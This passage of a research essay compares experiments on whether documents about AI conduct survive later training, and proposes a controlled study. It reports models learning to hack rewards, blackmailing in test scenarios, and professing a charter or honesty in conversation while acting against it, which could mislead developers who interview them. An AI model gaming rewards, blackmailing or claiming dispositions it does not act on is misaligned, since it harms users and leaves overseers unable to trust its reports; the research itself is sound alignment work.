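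Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents had already made the model more willing to blackmail someone in one scenario, but the result held without that scenario. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between hacking and bad conduct, and that this outweighed the reassuring message. They tested only one model on one set of problems. Their experiment also differs from pretraining because they started with a model already trained as an assistant and trained only a small set of added parameters.

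The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that training on documents can give a model a belief that it maintains in conversation. Jose and Stastny add that such a belief may not control what the model learns from later training. The studies also tested different kinds of belief. Jose and Stastny tested a judgement about conduct, whether cheating is acceptable. Slocum and colleagues tested factual beliefs, such as a baking temperature, and list judgements about conduct among the things they did not test.

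An honest disposition is more like the second kind. A model might say that it never bluffs, defend that claim for hours, and still learn to bluff from a faulty reward as quickly as any other model. A developer who interviewed the model to check whether the documents had worked would then be badly misled.

### How little it takes to override the documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured this with an invented shipping business in which a model assigns crews to trading runs. One set of documents described AI dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work fairly, and another described dispatchers who pick the cheapest crews. Each model was trained on 190 million tokens from one set, then trained as a general assistant, and then given 8,192 example assignments.

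At first, both motives led to the same answer in every example. In later cases where they led to different answers, the charter model followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. As in Li and colleagues' cheese experiment, the documents determined what the models learned from ambiguous examples.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time. Yet in conversation, the charter model's answers about the charter were as accurate as before and still expressed a preference for following rules over making money. Models of 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters were all sensitive to contrary examples, and training on far more documents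 didn't solve the problem.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of elasticity, because the much larger dataset had less influence on the model's final behavior. But the theorem is about how well a model still predicts a dataset, and the charter model could presumably still predict the charter data even though it had lost the tendency to act on the charter. Elasticity could therefore be real and still be little help to a developer who cares about how the model behaves.

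Two percent is a small proportion. Most popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", and ordinary post-training very likely rewards confident guesses at least sometimes. If honesty behaves like the charter, a few such rewards could undo the effect of many documents about admitting ignorance. However, the shipping examples were unusually clean, whereas real post-training mixes rewards for guessing with rewards for knowing the answer.

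Documents also had only a partial effect on rules that the later examples didn't cover. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in the documents but not in the examples. Training on the documents raised the rate at which the largest model followed these two rules from 19 to 53 percent, and the 27-billion-parameter model's rate from 26 to 37 percent. The gains were smaller when the documents described the rules without showing an AI applying them. In a second experiment, with an invented version of Python, the models followed rules missing from the examples less and less as fine-tuning went on.

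### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | Parameters | Later training | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion | Supervised and preference training | False claims |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Supervised and preference training | Better choices on similar questions |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Not public | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Less blackmail |
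| OpenAI | Not public | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Mainly choices on similar questions |
| Jose and Stastny | 70 billion | Reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating | No protection, and more misalignment |
| Baines and colleagues | 12 to 110 billion | Supervised training, 2% of it contrary | Knowledge of the charter, but not the conduct |

Model size explains little of this. Ji and colleagues found more rebound in larger models, but the largest model in that comparison had 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear trend with size for false claims. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, the midtraining documents reduced later misalignment in a 120-billion-parameter model, but not reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family. This inconsistency looks more like sensitivity to training settings than an effect of scale.

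The kind of post-training matters more. Baines and colleagues compared two kinds on the ambiguous shipping task, using a 26-billion-parameter model. The charter documents raised charter-following over a control model by 34 percent with supervised examples, but by only 8 percent with reinforcement learning. When they let the model write out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

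Reinforcement learning doesn't always wipe out the effect. Anthropic's gains lasted through it, as did some of the gains from the "quarantine" token in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. The behaviour that training rewards may matter more than the training method. Anthropic rewarded behaviour that agreed with its documents, OpenAI rewarded behaviour that had little to do with its documents, and Jose and Stastny rewarded the behaviour whose spread they were trying to contain. The documents were progressively less effective in that order. Three experiments with different models and documents can't establish this explanation, but it is simple and easy to test.

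The effect also depends on how closely the test resembles the documents. OpenAI's gap was widest on the questions that had inspired the documents, narrower on the textbook questions, and gone on the agentic tests. Tice and colleagues tested nothing as remote as those agentic tasks, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Anthropic's stories, however, did help in situations they had not described. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. This fits their view that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when post-training hasn't covered the situation.

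Jose and Stastny propose another explanation: documents can form new associations but don't easily override old ones. To test it, they wrote about 19,000 documents saying that models that hack rewards tend to judge actions by their consequences, an association the original model lacked. After learning to hack, the model gave this kind of moral reasoning much more often, but only if it had been trained on the documents. The documents could steer later training because there was no old association to override.

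Slocum and colleagues' results fit this, since plausible claims took hold better than absurd ones. The results for the "quarantine" token, which had no meaning before midtraining, fit it too. After the 120-billion-parameter model was midtrained on documents about the token, it was trained on harmful advice. It then gave misaligned answers in 17 percent of cases outside the subjects of that advice, compared with 41 percent for a model given the same prompts but not trained on the documents. But the charter was also entirely new, and 164 examples were enough to override it. Novelty seems to help a belief take hold, but not to protect it from later training that contradicts it.

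Honest conduct is probably closer to an old association. By midtraining, a model has already trained on text about deceptive robots, evasive salesmen and assistants that always have an answer, and documents about honest AI added then would have to compete with that text. Documents spread through pretraining would face less competition at the start, which might be one reason the false claims in Zhang and colleagues' study lasted.

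That possibility remains open because the negative results all come from documents added in midtraining or later, and the experiments that changed pretraining itself did not follow it with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The main reason to doubt it is that Tice and colleagues found that the effects of documents added at the very end survived post-training almost as well as those of documents spread throughout.

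### What a fair comparison would need

None of these experiments compared teaching honesty early in training with teaching it late under equal conditions. In Korbak and colleagues' 2023 study, the models that received feedback early got up to ten times as much of it as those that received it late. Jose and Stastny compared 200 million tokens of documents with a short prompt. At Anthropic, training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas lowered the average rate of misconduct on three tests from 22 percent to near zero. This result isn't directly comparable with the documents' drop from 65 to 19 percent, because the tests and starting points were different.

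A fairer experiment might go as follows:

1. Write one body of material about honest conduct in two forms, documents and conversations, with the same content and the same number of tokens.
2. Train four versions of a model. The first reads the documents throughout pretraining, the second reads them in midtraining, the third gets the conversations in post-training, and the fourth gets neither. Fill the gaps with neutral text, so that every version has the same amount of data and computing power at each stage.
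3. Give all four the same further training, including reinforcement learning for reasoning, after the honesty conversations. Otherwise the third version would take the test straight after its lesson.
4. In some runs, let a small share of the later rewards favour confident guesses, and vary that share.
5. Test honesty before and after each later stage with a direct measure such as MASK. Test separately whether it admits ignorance and whether it misleads people with true statements.

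Equal token counts don't guarantee equal computing power, since reinforcement learning, for example, uses much of its computing power to generate answers. The experimenters would have to match both quantities or report results for each. They would also need tests that don't resemble the training material. Finally, they would need several runs and several saved copies of each version, given how much Wen and colleagues saw models fluctuate during pretraining.

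The cost would be manageable. A full run of Tice and colleagues' model cost about $35,000, and the last three versions could share the same ordinary pretraining, so three repeats with the documents and three without would cost around $210,000, plus the later stages. But a model of that size may give inconsistent answers too often for MASK to identify many beliefs, and a larger one would cost much more.

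A fifth version could receive half the material as documents and half as conversations. If documents change what a model learns from later examples, this version should end up more honest than one that received all the material in a single form.
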